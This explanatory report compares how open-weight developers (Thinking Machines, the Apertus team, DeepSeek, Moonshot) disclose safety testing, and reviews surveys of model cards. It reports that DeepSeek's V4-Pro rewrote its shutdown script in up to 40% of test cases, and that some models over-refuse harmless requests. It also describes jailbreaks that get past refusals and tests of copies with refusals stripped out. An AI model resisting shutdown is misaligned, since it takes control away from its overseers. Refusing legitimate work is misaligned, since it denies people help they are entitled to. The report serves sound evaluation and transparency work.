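- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under test.

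Thinking Machines reported finding no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully raise risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also ran a fine-tuning study meant to show the model's worst case. From all three sources of evidence, it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), available on release day, contains much less evidence than this list suggests. Its only safety scores concern refusals. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but all nine models in the table scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test barely separates them. FORTRESS, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, separates them better. Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests, the highest of the open models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful requests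 but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, presumably because it refused many legitimate requests.

For weapons and hacking, the card says the company tested copies with their refusals suppressed and found no "risk of material uplift" beyond what open models already offered. It doesn't define "material" or give hazard scores for Inkling as released, the altered copies or rival models. In the invented example, this would mean reporting the 98 but not the 25, the 43 or the 40. Suppressing refusals is also a weaker test than OpenAI's, since it shows what the model already knows but not how much it could learn from further training on the subject. The company later referred to a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. This may have been a more demanding test, but the card does not describe one.

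### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of models from a Swiss public project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is fully open, with public weights, data, training code and evaluation code. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, comes in 8 and 70 billion parameter sizes. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested the models' dangerous abilities separately from their refusals.

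The developers reviewed safety in three stages. First, they trained the models to behave safely with ordinary users and tracked how often the models refused harmless requests. Next, they ran standard benchmarks. Finally, they checked every release candidate by hand and gave outsiders early access. At this stage, a single risk that was both likely and serious could block the release.

Their benchmark results are unusually direct evidence that refusing to answer is different from not knowing the answer. Between the first and last stages of the 8-billion-parameter model's safety and instruction training, its refusal rate on a set of harmful-looking requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Most of these requests are actually harmless, so much of the rise is over-refusal. Over the same stages, its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, rose slightly, from 51.7% to 53.4%.

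Xu and colleagues also published figures that a company would be tempted to leave out. On HarmBench, another safety test, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of requests that used human-written tricks to get round refusals. The researchers concluded that the main protection against misuse was the models' limited ability. Their WMDP comparison partly supports this. The larger Apertus scored 56.7%, against 57.1% for Meta's older Llama 3.3 of the same size. On this one test, an attacker would gain nothing by switching from Llama to Apertus, although the 0.4-point difference is too small to rank the two models.

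The manual check covered nine areas, from weapons to false statements about private people, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For malicious uses, the team tested copies that did not refuse requests alongside the normal models. These copies produced realistic-looking weapons instructions, but the team judged that none was enough on its own to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The team left home-made biological and nuclear weapons out of this scenario because they need specialised equipment or materials, and because it considered such tests a lower priority for medium-sized models. OpenAI had treated biology as the area where gpt-oss was most capable, so the two reports cover rather different questions about weapons.

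The outside evaluators were Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Orange found that the models were of limited use for attacks, and much less useful for them than other common open models. Xu and colleagues do not say which of the weapons findings, if any, came from Spiez.

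Apertus did badly on some tests. In Serbian, the models often failed to warn users about harmful health advice, but the team did not block the release because Apertus still did better than other common open models. This marginal-risk reasoning does little to help Serbian speakers who get bad medical advice.

The team withheld the criteria for its manual check, reasoning that a precise description of useful help with a crime could itself help a criminal. It offers the full review report on request and published a list of gaps. For example, a benchmark on how the model relates to its users was not ready in time, and the team did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. It ran manual tests for suicide and self-harm but didn't report the results, because it could not be sure the tests measured what they should.

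### What a reader can check

| Evidence | gpt-oss | Inkling | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal scores | Published for both models | Published beside rivals' scores | Published, including failures against tricks |
| Hazard results with refusals removed | Published, mostly as charts | Conclusion in the model card, without scores | Described in words, with more detail on request |
| Hazard results after further harmful training | Published for the larger model | No scores in the model card | None reported |
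| Comparison with other open models | Scores in biology, none in hacking | Described in words | Scores for the released models only |
| Outside testers | Named, and METR wrote its own account | Named, with findings summarised by the company | Named, with some findings summarised by the team |
| Training data | Described in general terms | Described in general terms | Public |

OpenAI gives the best evidence about an attacker's version of its model. A reader can follow the reasoning from scores to conclusion and see its weaknesses, such as the comparison with rival models that had not been altered. Repeating the work is harder, because OpenAI kept the altered copies and some of the test questions private. Both choices are defensible, since publishing the copies would have saved attackers the work of making their own, and publishing the questions would have let them leak into the training data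 of later models.

Apertus offers the most to researchers who want to rerun the tests. The benchmarks and evaluation code are public, and researchers can check the training data for dangerous material or test answers. However, outsiders can't repeat the part of its review that could have stopped the release. Inkling's testers are named, and a company would be taking a risk if it misreported their findings, but readers of the model card have to trust the conclusion about weapons and hacking.

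Apertus also shows that a developer with less money than OpenAI can do a useful part of this work. Its team tested copies without refusals for every release candidate, which takes far less computing and expertise than training a model to be as harmful as possible.

None of the three developers published, before testing, what result would have stopped it from releasing the weights. OpenAI kept its thresholds internal, Thinking Machines did not define "material", and the Apertus team withheld its criteria. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a developer applied a fixed rule or decided afterwards that the scores were acceptable. As a practical compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests. Reviewers bound to secrecy could then at least confirm that the thresholds had not changed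 after the results came in.

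## What do developers of open models report?

Most developers of open models don't publish anything about how dangerous an altered copy of their model could be, though OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus team have. Between late 2025 and October 2026, researchers published six surveys of what developers report. In one, 99.6% of popular open models had a model card. In another, one model family in 37 met the researchers' standard for evaluation. These figures can both be right because the researchers read different documents and applied different criteria.

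### Tests of altered copies

The strictest standard comes from RAND, an American research institute. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

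RAND's summary does not define the four approaches or name the successful family, though gpt-oss is the obvious guess. The figure therefore shows that developers rarely meet this standard, but not which part they find hardest. The researchers also set the standard themselves, and RAND published it in May 2026, after the last model in the sample had come out, so developers that fell short were not breaking an agreed rule.

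Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the RAND study, had already led a smaller review that gives more detail. Casper and colleagues started with the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face by October 15, 2025, counting only those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They took the most downloaded model from each, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, gpt-oss and IBM's Granite 3.3. Then they read the technical reports and model cards for any mention of five safeguards:

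- removing dangerous material from the training data
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing copies that someone has tampered with
- releasing the model in stages
- tracing where copies of the model, or models derived from it, end up

They coded how much developers wrote about each safeguard as nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. Of the 50 entries, covering ten models and five safeguards, 43 were "no mention". Six developers wrote about data curation. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences each, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft a paragraph each, and IBM a section. Some of these passages describe later safety training rather than filtering of the original training text, and filtering is more likely to survive tampering. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss was the only test of a modified model. No developer mentioned any of the other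 three safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also checked image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. They list six in their table but give the number as five in their text. The documents for two of them, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, included a few sentences about data curation. The researchers found nothing else they looked for in the documents for any of the six.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They deliberately excluded separate guard models, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs, because users can switch them off. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all published such models. They also excluded ordinary refusal tests, so a developer with five blanks may still have published more familiar safety results.

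The omissions also differ in how much they reveal. Outside testers could usually undo the best-known methods for making a model resist tampering within a few hundred steps of further training, so developers had little worth reporting about these methods. Developers have less reason to omit tests of altered copies. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. These tests have no standard procedure, and their results depend heavily on the settings, but a developer that can afford to train a popular model can afford a basic version.

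The review's finding on staged release is already out of date. Z.AI did not mention staged release for GLM-4.5, which the review covered, but it released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026.

### Safety words on model cards

Chae and colleagues did a much larger but cruder count for their proposal to combine model cards, usage policies and licences. They used the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026.

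| What the documents contained | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

A keyword search of the cards covered 12 risk categories taken from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and words about bias in 183.

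The word lists are the survey's main weakness. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and weapons, "environment" towards environmental harm, and "synthetic" towards abusive content. Almost every launch document praises a model's capabilities, so it is very unlikely that half of these cards discuss weapons. The 75.2% for safety-related fields seems to come from the same word count and probably shares the problem. The true figure for popular models probably lies between 75.2% and the 2.2% that Chakraborti and colleagues found when they looked for actual descriptions of risks, mostly on hobbyists' models.

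Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's separate usage policy for Qwen, which Qwen's model cards don't mention. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would have raised the share of models with a usage policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. Leaving it out is defensible, since someone who downloads Qwen from its page wouldn't learn that the policy exists.

Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related words in a model card. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many such words and Qwen few. The earlier study of 32,000 model cards found that detailed cards moderately increased downloads. The two results may not conflict, because all 500 models here are popular and the sample can't show whether a good card helps an obscure model find users. Because one company can have dozens of models in the top 500, the percentages largely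 reflect the habits of a few big developers.

### Evaluations that outsiders can't repeat

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found, among other things, that a card can report many tests and still give outsiders too little information to repeat them. It scored 13 companies, rather than individual cards, on 100 indicators covering matters such as training data sources, energy use, evaluations and usage policies. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

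Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed a wide range of evaluations of their flagship models, covering abilities and risks. But they often said too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the test questions.

The scores partly reflect whether a company cooperated. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and 30% agreed to submit a report on their own practices. For the other six companies that they scored, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers gathered public information, using an AI agent to help find what they had missed. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Evaluations are only one of the topics that the index covers, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company's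 safety testing is poor.

An audit published in October 2026 looked more closely at overlap. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, read the documents for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen of the models were open-weight and eight were closed. Each release could earn five points, one for each of these disclosures:

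- the mix of languages in the training data
- any test in several languages
- the languages that the tests covered
- a technique for detecting overlap
- the results of an overlap check

Thirty-five per cent of the releases reported no multilingual test, and 87% gave no analysis of overlap between training and test data. The three that did, Llama 3, Gemma and gpt-oss, were all open-weight. Even three may be too many, because gpt-oss got credit for TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from unpublished laboratory procedures. Such a test avoids overlap but does not measure overlap in other tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave credit for naming a technique, whereas the index by Wan and colleagues required adequate disclosure. This difference helps explain why Uppadhyay and colleagues counted three releases while Wan and colleagues counted no companies.

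The missing information matters because overlap between training data and test questions seems to be common on older tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared how seven downloadable models handled the original test questions and nine rewordings of them. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it before. They found signs of memorisation in 67.9% of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, a 2019 test of recognising paraphrases, and 45.5% on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems from 2022. They found none on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages from late 2024. Detection methods can disagree widely, though. Earlier researchers had flagged all seven models they checked on the translation test FLORES, but this method flagged only 1.2% of combinations.

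The audit covers only 23 releases, so one developer can noticeably shift its averages. Its five points also cover languages and overlap, so a high score is not evidence that a developer tested for dangerous abilities.

### Bias, energy use and labour

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released open or closed models. It checked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as toxic or violent text, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content.

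Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report got 0 if it did not mention the topic, 1 if it said only "our model can exhibit bias", and 2 if it gave a result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, without much explanation of the method. A score of 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.72. Meta (1.18) and Google (1.17) had the highest averages among the 16 developers the paper compares, while Z.AI and AI21 Labs had the lowest, at 0.29. DeepSeek (0.77) and OpenAI (0.74) had similar averages. Sensitive content got the most attention on average, while only about 12% of the reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

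Outside researchers' evaluations averaged 2.62, but the comparison with developers favors outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these seven topics, so an outsider who ignored bias was left out of the sample instead of scoring 0, as a developer would. The gap shows that outsiders who study a topic usually explain their work well, but not that they cover every model.

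The survey does not cover weapons or hacking, so OpenAI's worst-case work on gpt-oss would not have raised its score. It also weights all seven topics equally in its averages, although a hospital choosing a model may care far more about unequal performance than about training costs.

### Are open developers more forthcoming than closed ones?

Two of the surveys give averages for open and closed developers, and open developers score higher in both. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the five companies whose flagship models are open-weight outscored the other eight in every domain. The published group averages imply a mean of about 50 for the open companies and 35 for the closed ones.

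That lead depends on two companies. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta averaged 30. The top three also included Writer, a closed developer. Without the top three, the three remaining open companies and the seven closed ones both average about 30. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers. Business customers may well ask for documentation that consumers wouldn't read. If so, a company's customers are a better guide to its transparency than whether it publishes weights.

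Some of the open companies' advantage is automatic, because publishing a model's weights reveals its size and design. Six of the eight closed companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models. The index classifies each company by its flagship model, so OpenAI and Google count as closed even though both have released open-weight models. As a result, the index can't show whether a company documents its open models better than its closed ones.

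In the October 2026 audit, open-weight releases averaged 2.47 points out of 5 and closed ones 0.75. The largest differences were in reporting about languages. Sixty per cent of the open releases disclosed the mix of languages in their training data, but none of the closed ones did. The share that listed the languages tested was 73% for open releases and 12% for closed ones.

Open releases lose their lead on safety tests in languages other than English. Developers reported such tests for only four of the 23 releases. Two were Claude models from Anthropic, out of eight closed releases, and two were Cohere models with downloadable weights, out of 15 open ones. These counts are too small to rank the groups. Inkling and Apertus 1.5 evidently were not in the sample, since their developers tested safety in several languages.

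Neither survey compares how open and closed developers report on dangerous abilities. Paskov and colleagues reviewed only open-weight models, and all the language models in Casper and colleagues' sample were open-weight too.

### One card, six surveys

Suppose a small company releases an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card has a table of coding scores and two sentences: "The model has strong coding capabilities in agentic environments. Its answers may contain bias." This card would get very different results in the six surveys.

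| Survey | What the researchers look for | Result for the imagined card |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | A card, a licence, a usage policy and safety-related words | A card, a licence and words in 4 of the 12 risk categories, but no policy |
| Reuel and colleagues | Detail on seven social impacts | 1 out of 3 for bias and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.14 |
| Wan and colleagues | 100 kinds of information about a whole company | A few points at most, for example for basic facts about the model |
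| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Five disclosures on languages and overlap | 0 out of 5 |
| Casper and colleagues | Five safeguards suited to open weights | "No mention" for all five |
| Paskov and colleagues | Four evaluation approaches for open weights | Presumably none |

In the first survey, this card would look like evidence of fairly good practice, although it contains no useful information about risk. Real companies' standing also depends on what is measured. AI21 Labs came third of 13 in the transparency index with a score of 66, but its average of 0.29 for social impacts was among the lowest. The index gave it credit for matters that Reuel and colleagues did not study. DeepSeek scored well below the average company in the index, but about the same as OpenAI for social impacts.

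The percentages also have different denominators. If a company publishes 50 popular versions of one model with the same card, they count as 50 models in Chae and colleagues' sample but as one family in RAND's. An average weighted by downloads would give a different figure again, because a few models account for much of the use. Figures are most reliable for comparing developers when researchers read the documents and scored their substance, as Reuel and colleagues did for social impacts and Wan and colleagues did for companies. For tests of altered copies, the small review by Casper and colleagues is the most informative, because it names each model and what its documents cover.

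### What developers report most and least

Developers almost always publish a model card and usually state a licence. Reuel and colleagues describe general capability evaluations as widespread. The risk developers write about most is toxic and other sensitive content. People who work on models told Reuel and colleagues that companies understand how toxic answers could damage their reputation, and that researchers have developed better ways to measure toxicity. Six of the ten developers in Casper's sample mentioned removing harmful data, mostly briefly.

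Developers of open models rarely report train–test overlap, tests of altered copies of their models, or safety in languages other than English, and they almost never report on the labour behind their data. Privacy and labour are hard to report on because researchers lack reliable ways to measure the problems. One interviewee said that designing new evaluation frameworks takes an enormous amount of time. Reporting overlap is commercially awkward because a developer that found a lot of it would have to explain why anyone should trust its benchmark scores.

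Energy use is different because developers know how to report it and used to do so. One company representative told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Another said that companies run these evaluations only when they help people adopt the product, affect business results or are required by regulators. These are anonymous remarks from a handful of people, but they fit the pattern of developers reporting coding scores, which help sell a model, and leaving out emissions and moderators' pay, which can only cause them trouble.

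### Has reporting changed?

The transparency index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Changes in method account for some of the rise and fall. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies used them to publish previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

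The method does not explain all of the fall. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half, and Mistral's fell by 37, more than two-thirds. Of the six companies that the index has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The decline was common but not universal, as IBM and Writer improved significantly over the final year.

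Reuel and colleagues offer a better test of change because they used the same scale for every year. Release reports averaged 2.25 out of 3 on environmental costs in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. Over the same period, the average for all seven topics fell from 1.25 to 0.66, with a low of 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. However, the early averages are based on very few models, only four in the third quarter of 2022, and several of those early models came from research projects such as BLOOM. Part of the fall reflects the arrival of many commercial developers that never reported much.

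Comparing successive models from one company avoids that problem. These are the scores for Meta's open-weight models:

| Model | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (2022) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.43 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
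| Llama 3.3 (2024) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 |

Meta stopped giving detailed results on bias and sensitive content at release, but, unlike most of the industry, it kept reporting its environmental impact in detail. Google's reporting on its open Gemma models declined similarly. The first two generations had average reporting scores of 1.43 and 1.57, while Gemma 3 averaged 0.86, and its score for bias reporting fell from 2 to 0.

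Meta published its long Llama 3 paper three months after releasing the model. Reuel and colleagues' analysis of change over time considered only what developers reported at release, so the paper probably did not count toward Llama 3's scores. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from developers publishing their results later.

No survey has measured how reporting on dangerous abilities has changed. Casper and colleagues found one test of a modified model among ten popular releases in October 2025, and Paskov and colleagues found that one of 37 model families met all four of their approaches by April 2026. The samples and standards differ too much to show a trend. Inkling and Apertus 1.5, whose developers both tested copies with the refusals removed, came out after the RAND review closed.

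## How have DeepSeek and Moonshot changed what they disclose?

DeepSeek and Moonshot both release strong open-weight models often, and both said more about dangerous abilities in late 2026 than they had at earlier launches. Their records, like Meta's, are easiest to judge one release at a time.

### R1 and the referees

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a research paper and under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In the paper, DeepSeek explained how it had taught R1 to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and compared R1's scores with those of OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition for school pupils, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek also described two training methods that it had tried without success.

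DeepSeek's R1 paper mentioned safety mainly to explain a weak score. R1 did worse than the earlier V3 model on a set of factual questions in Chinese, and DeepSeek said this was because safety training had made R1 refuse some of them. The paper reported no refusal rate and no test of whether R1 would help with weapons or hacking.

*Nature* published a revised version on September 17, 2025, after review by eight referees. Several objected that the manuscript had too little information about safety testing, including how easily someone could build a harmful application on the model. DeepSeek responded by adding a safety report to the supplementary material.

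The report begins with the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Software checks each conversation against a list of keywords, and the V3 model then reviews the ones it flags. DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without these filters, using four kinds of test:

- six public safety benchmarks
- 1,120 questions of its own, in Chinese and English
- a safety test in 50 languages
- more than 2,000 jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get round a model's refusals, attached to harmful questions

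In the 50-language test, R1 scored 85.9% with the filters on, close to the 88.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested. Without the filters, which is how people who downloaded R1 received it, it scored 74.2%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 75.2%. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was moderately safe on its own and much safer behind the filters. Jailbreaks made every model in the comparison give more unsafe answers, and DeepSeek reported that open models were more vulnerable to them than closed ones.

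The *Nature* version also discussed train–test overlap, which few developers report. DeepSeek had removed about six million texts from its mathematics training data because they matched test questions, and it acknowledged that this method would miss paraphrases. DeepSeek also tested R1 on questions published after the model's release.

Peer review led to real disclosure, but only eight months after the weights came out, too late to affect the release. The tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but not how much a copy fine-tuned to cause harm could help an attacker.

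DeepSeek may have known more about this than it published. In the same week, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models internally for frontier risks. The newspaper noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* attributed this secrecy partly to the authorities' caution about the subject.

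### V3.2 and V4

Reporting safety tests like those in *Nature* did not become routine with DeepSeek's next major release, V3.2, on December 1, 2025. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek acknowledged other weaknesses, including that V3.2 knew less about the world than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. But the release documents mentioned no safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have done some, but users had no results to consult, even though the company had published such results less than three months earlier.

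DeepSeek's formal model card for V3.2 is dated April 17, 2026, four and a half months after the model's release (DeepSeek, 2026). A week later, the company launched V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 285 billion, under the MIT licence. According to *DeepSeek V4*, a timeline on a personal website, it posted a technical report the same day.

The separate V4 card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses and training data but gives no evaluation results. Its one sentence on intended use describes V4 as suitable for everyday question answering and general agent tasks. Its acceptable-use policy entry refers API customers to DeepSeek's terms of service and, for people who download the weights, lists only the MIT licence.

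In the passage on training data, DeepSeek says it uses public web data and licensed data and filters out personal information. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 transparency index, had already quoted the sentences about public data and given DeepSeek 0 for its account of how it acquires data. DeepSeek put existing text into a more official format without adding the missing detail.

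That spring, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page similarly listed reports and cards for V4 and V3.2 but omitted R1, the model with the fullest published safety tests.

DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August. The card for that version, reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, gives the harness, effort level and sampling settings behind the coding scores. It also reports results on two of DeepSeek's internal test sets, which outsiders cannot rerun. DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to evaluate this version for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, states that the evaluators designed the tests themselves and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. This was a large change from V3.2, although the results again came out months after the weights.

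### The December 2026 policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through society. It covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological dangers
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

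*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the policy works. In each area, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in a given channel would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter because, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a model that can deceive people poses a different risk from one that also tends to do so.

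DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and uses the results to assign it one of three tiers in each risk area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
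| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, regardless of how its model compares with others. Suppose a new model is average overall and L1 in three areas, but matches the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek could not publish the model's weights unless it found that the risk was far enough below the red line for cyberattacks. If it found the remaining risk unacceptable, it could pause the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

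The tiers have a weakness, because the L1 boundary depends on what other companies release. If the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, a DeepSeek model that scores 80 is at least L2 and needs extra analysis. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 even though it is no safer. Concordia's results suggest that this matters in practice. Concordia found V4-Pro's dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area, which would probably make it L1 throughout and exempt it from red-line analysis, yet V4-Pro also beat human baselines on some biology tests.

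DeepSeek estimates risk by recording each harm's severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the new model's marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. Tracking the cumulative contribution should catch a series of small increases that a comparison with the latest rival would miss. But the policy does not publicly explain how much cumulative risk would be too much.

### Two decisions for one model

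DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It could therefore sell access to a model that it judged too dangerous to release for download. This makes sense as a safety measure because DeepSeek keeps control of a hosted model.

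For the same reason, DeepSeek turns off its service filters when it tests a model it may release for download. This can change the results considerably. In Concordia's tests where V4-Pro faced shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

News reports differ slightly on which models need these tests. 程 lists the tests among the conditions for L2, while 刘 reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas. The broader version is more sensible, because DeepSeek can't tell whether a downloadable model belongs in L1 without knowing how it behaves with the filters off. Neither version requires DeepSeek to further train a copy of the model to be harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

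The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the people who run safety evaluations must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. That separation protects the testers, but the committee includes people with an interest in shipping the product and is not required to include outside experts.

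### What DeepSeek has promised to publish

The policy commits DeepSeek to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Each card must summarize the evaluation results, including any outside evaluations, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. At least some of these requirements would be new compared with the V4 card from April.

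| Information | V4 card, April 2026 | Cards under the December policy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and licence | Given | Required |
| Intended uses | One general sentence | Required |
| Known limits | None | Required |
| Training data and personal information | General description | Required |
| Statement that DeepSeek assessed the model, with the risk areas covered | None | Required |
| Evaluation results | None | Summary required |
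| Reasons for the release | None | Required |
| Full red-line analysis | None | Not required |

DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the evidence for its hardest decisions. It must record the safety margin for an L3 model only internally, and ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. A model card could meet the requirement for a summary with a few lines such as "the model remained within acceptable limits for cyberattacks". Thinking Machines' conclusion about Inkling's weapons and hacking risks was hardly longer. The same requirement would also allow DeepSeek to publish its scores, rival models' scores and margins of error, so its first card will show more about its disclosure than the policy does.

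The promise applies to models that DeepSeek releases. If it kept a model entirely private after a bad result, there would be no card, and outsiders might never learn of the result.

Another promise conflicts with DeepSeek's current practice. According to 程, the policy's measures for open weights include licence and acceptable-use terms covering the four kinds of harm. The MIT licence does not forbid any use, and a separate usage policy would carry little legal weight beside it.

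DeepSeek will review its AI risk management policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. DeepSeek has also promised to watch for public reports of problems after a release and to accept complaints from outsiders.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service in July 2026. When it released the weights, it also published some of the supporting infrastructure and the model card, which had fuller notes on capability tests.

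Moonshot left dangerous capabilities out of its launch comparison. The period between the hosted launch and the release of the weights would have been a good time to test for them and publish the results.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot treated hacking very differently three months later. In late October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it described as its most capable model of around 3 trillion parameters, and said it had deliberately weakened the model's ability to attack computer systems. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

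Moonshot also published a comparison that few developers provide, between K3.1 Pro and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. It ran both through an internal test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on this test.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
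| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released to customers | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Similar version without the safeguards | 90.5% | 9.5% |
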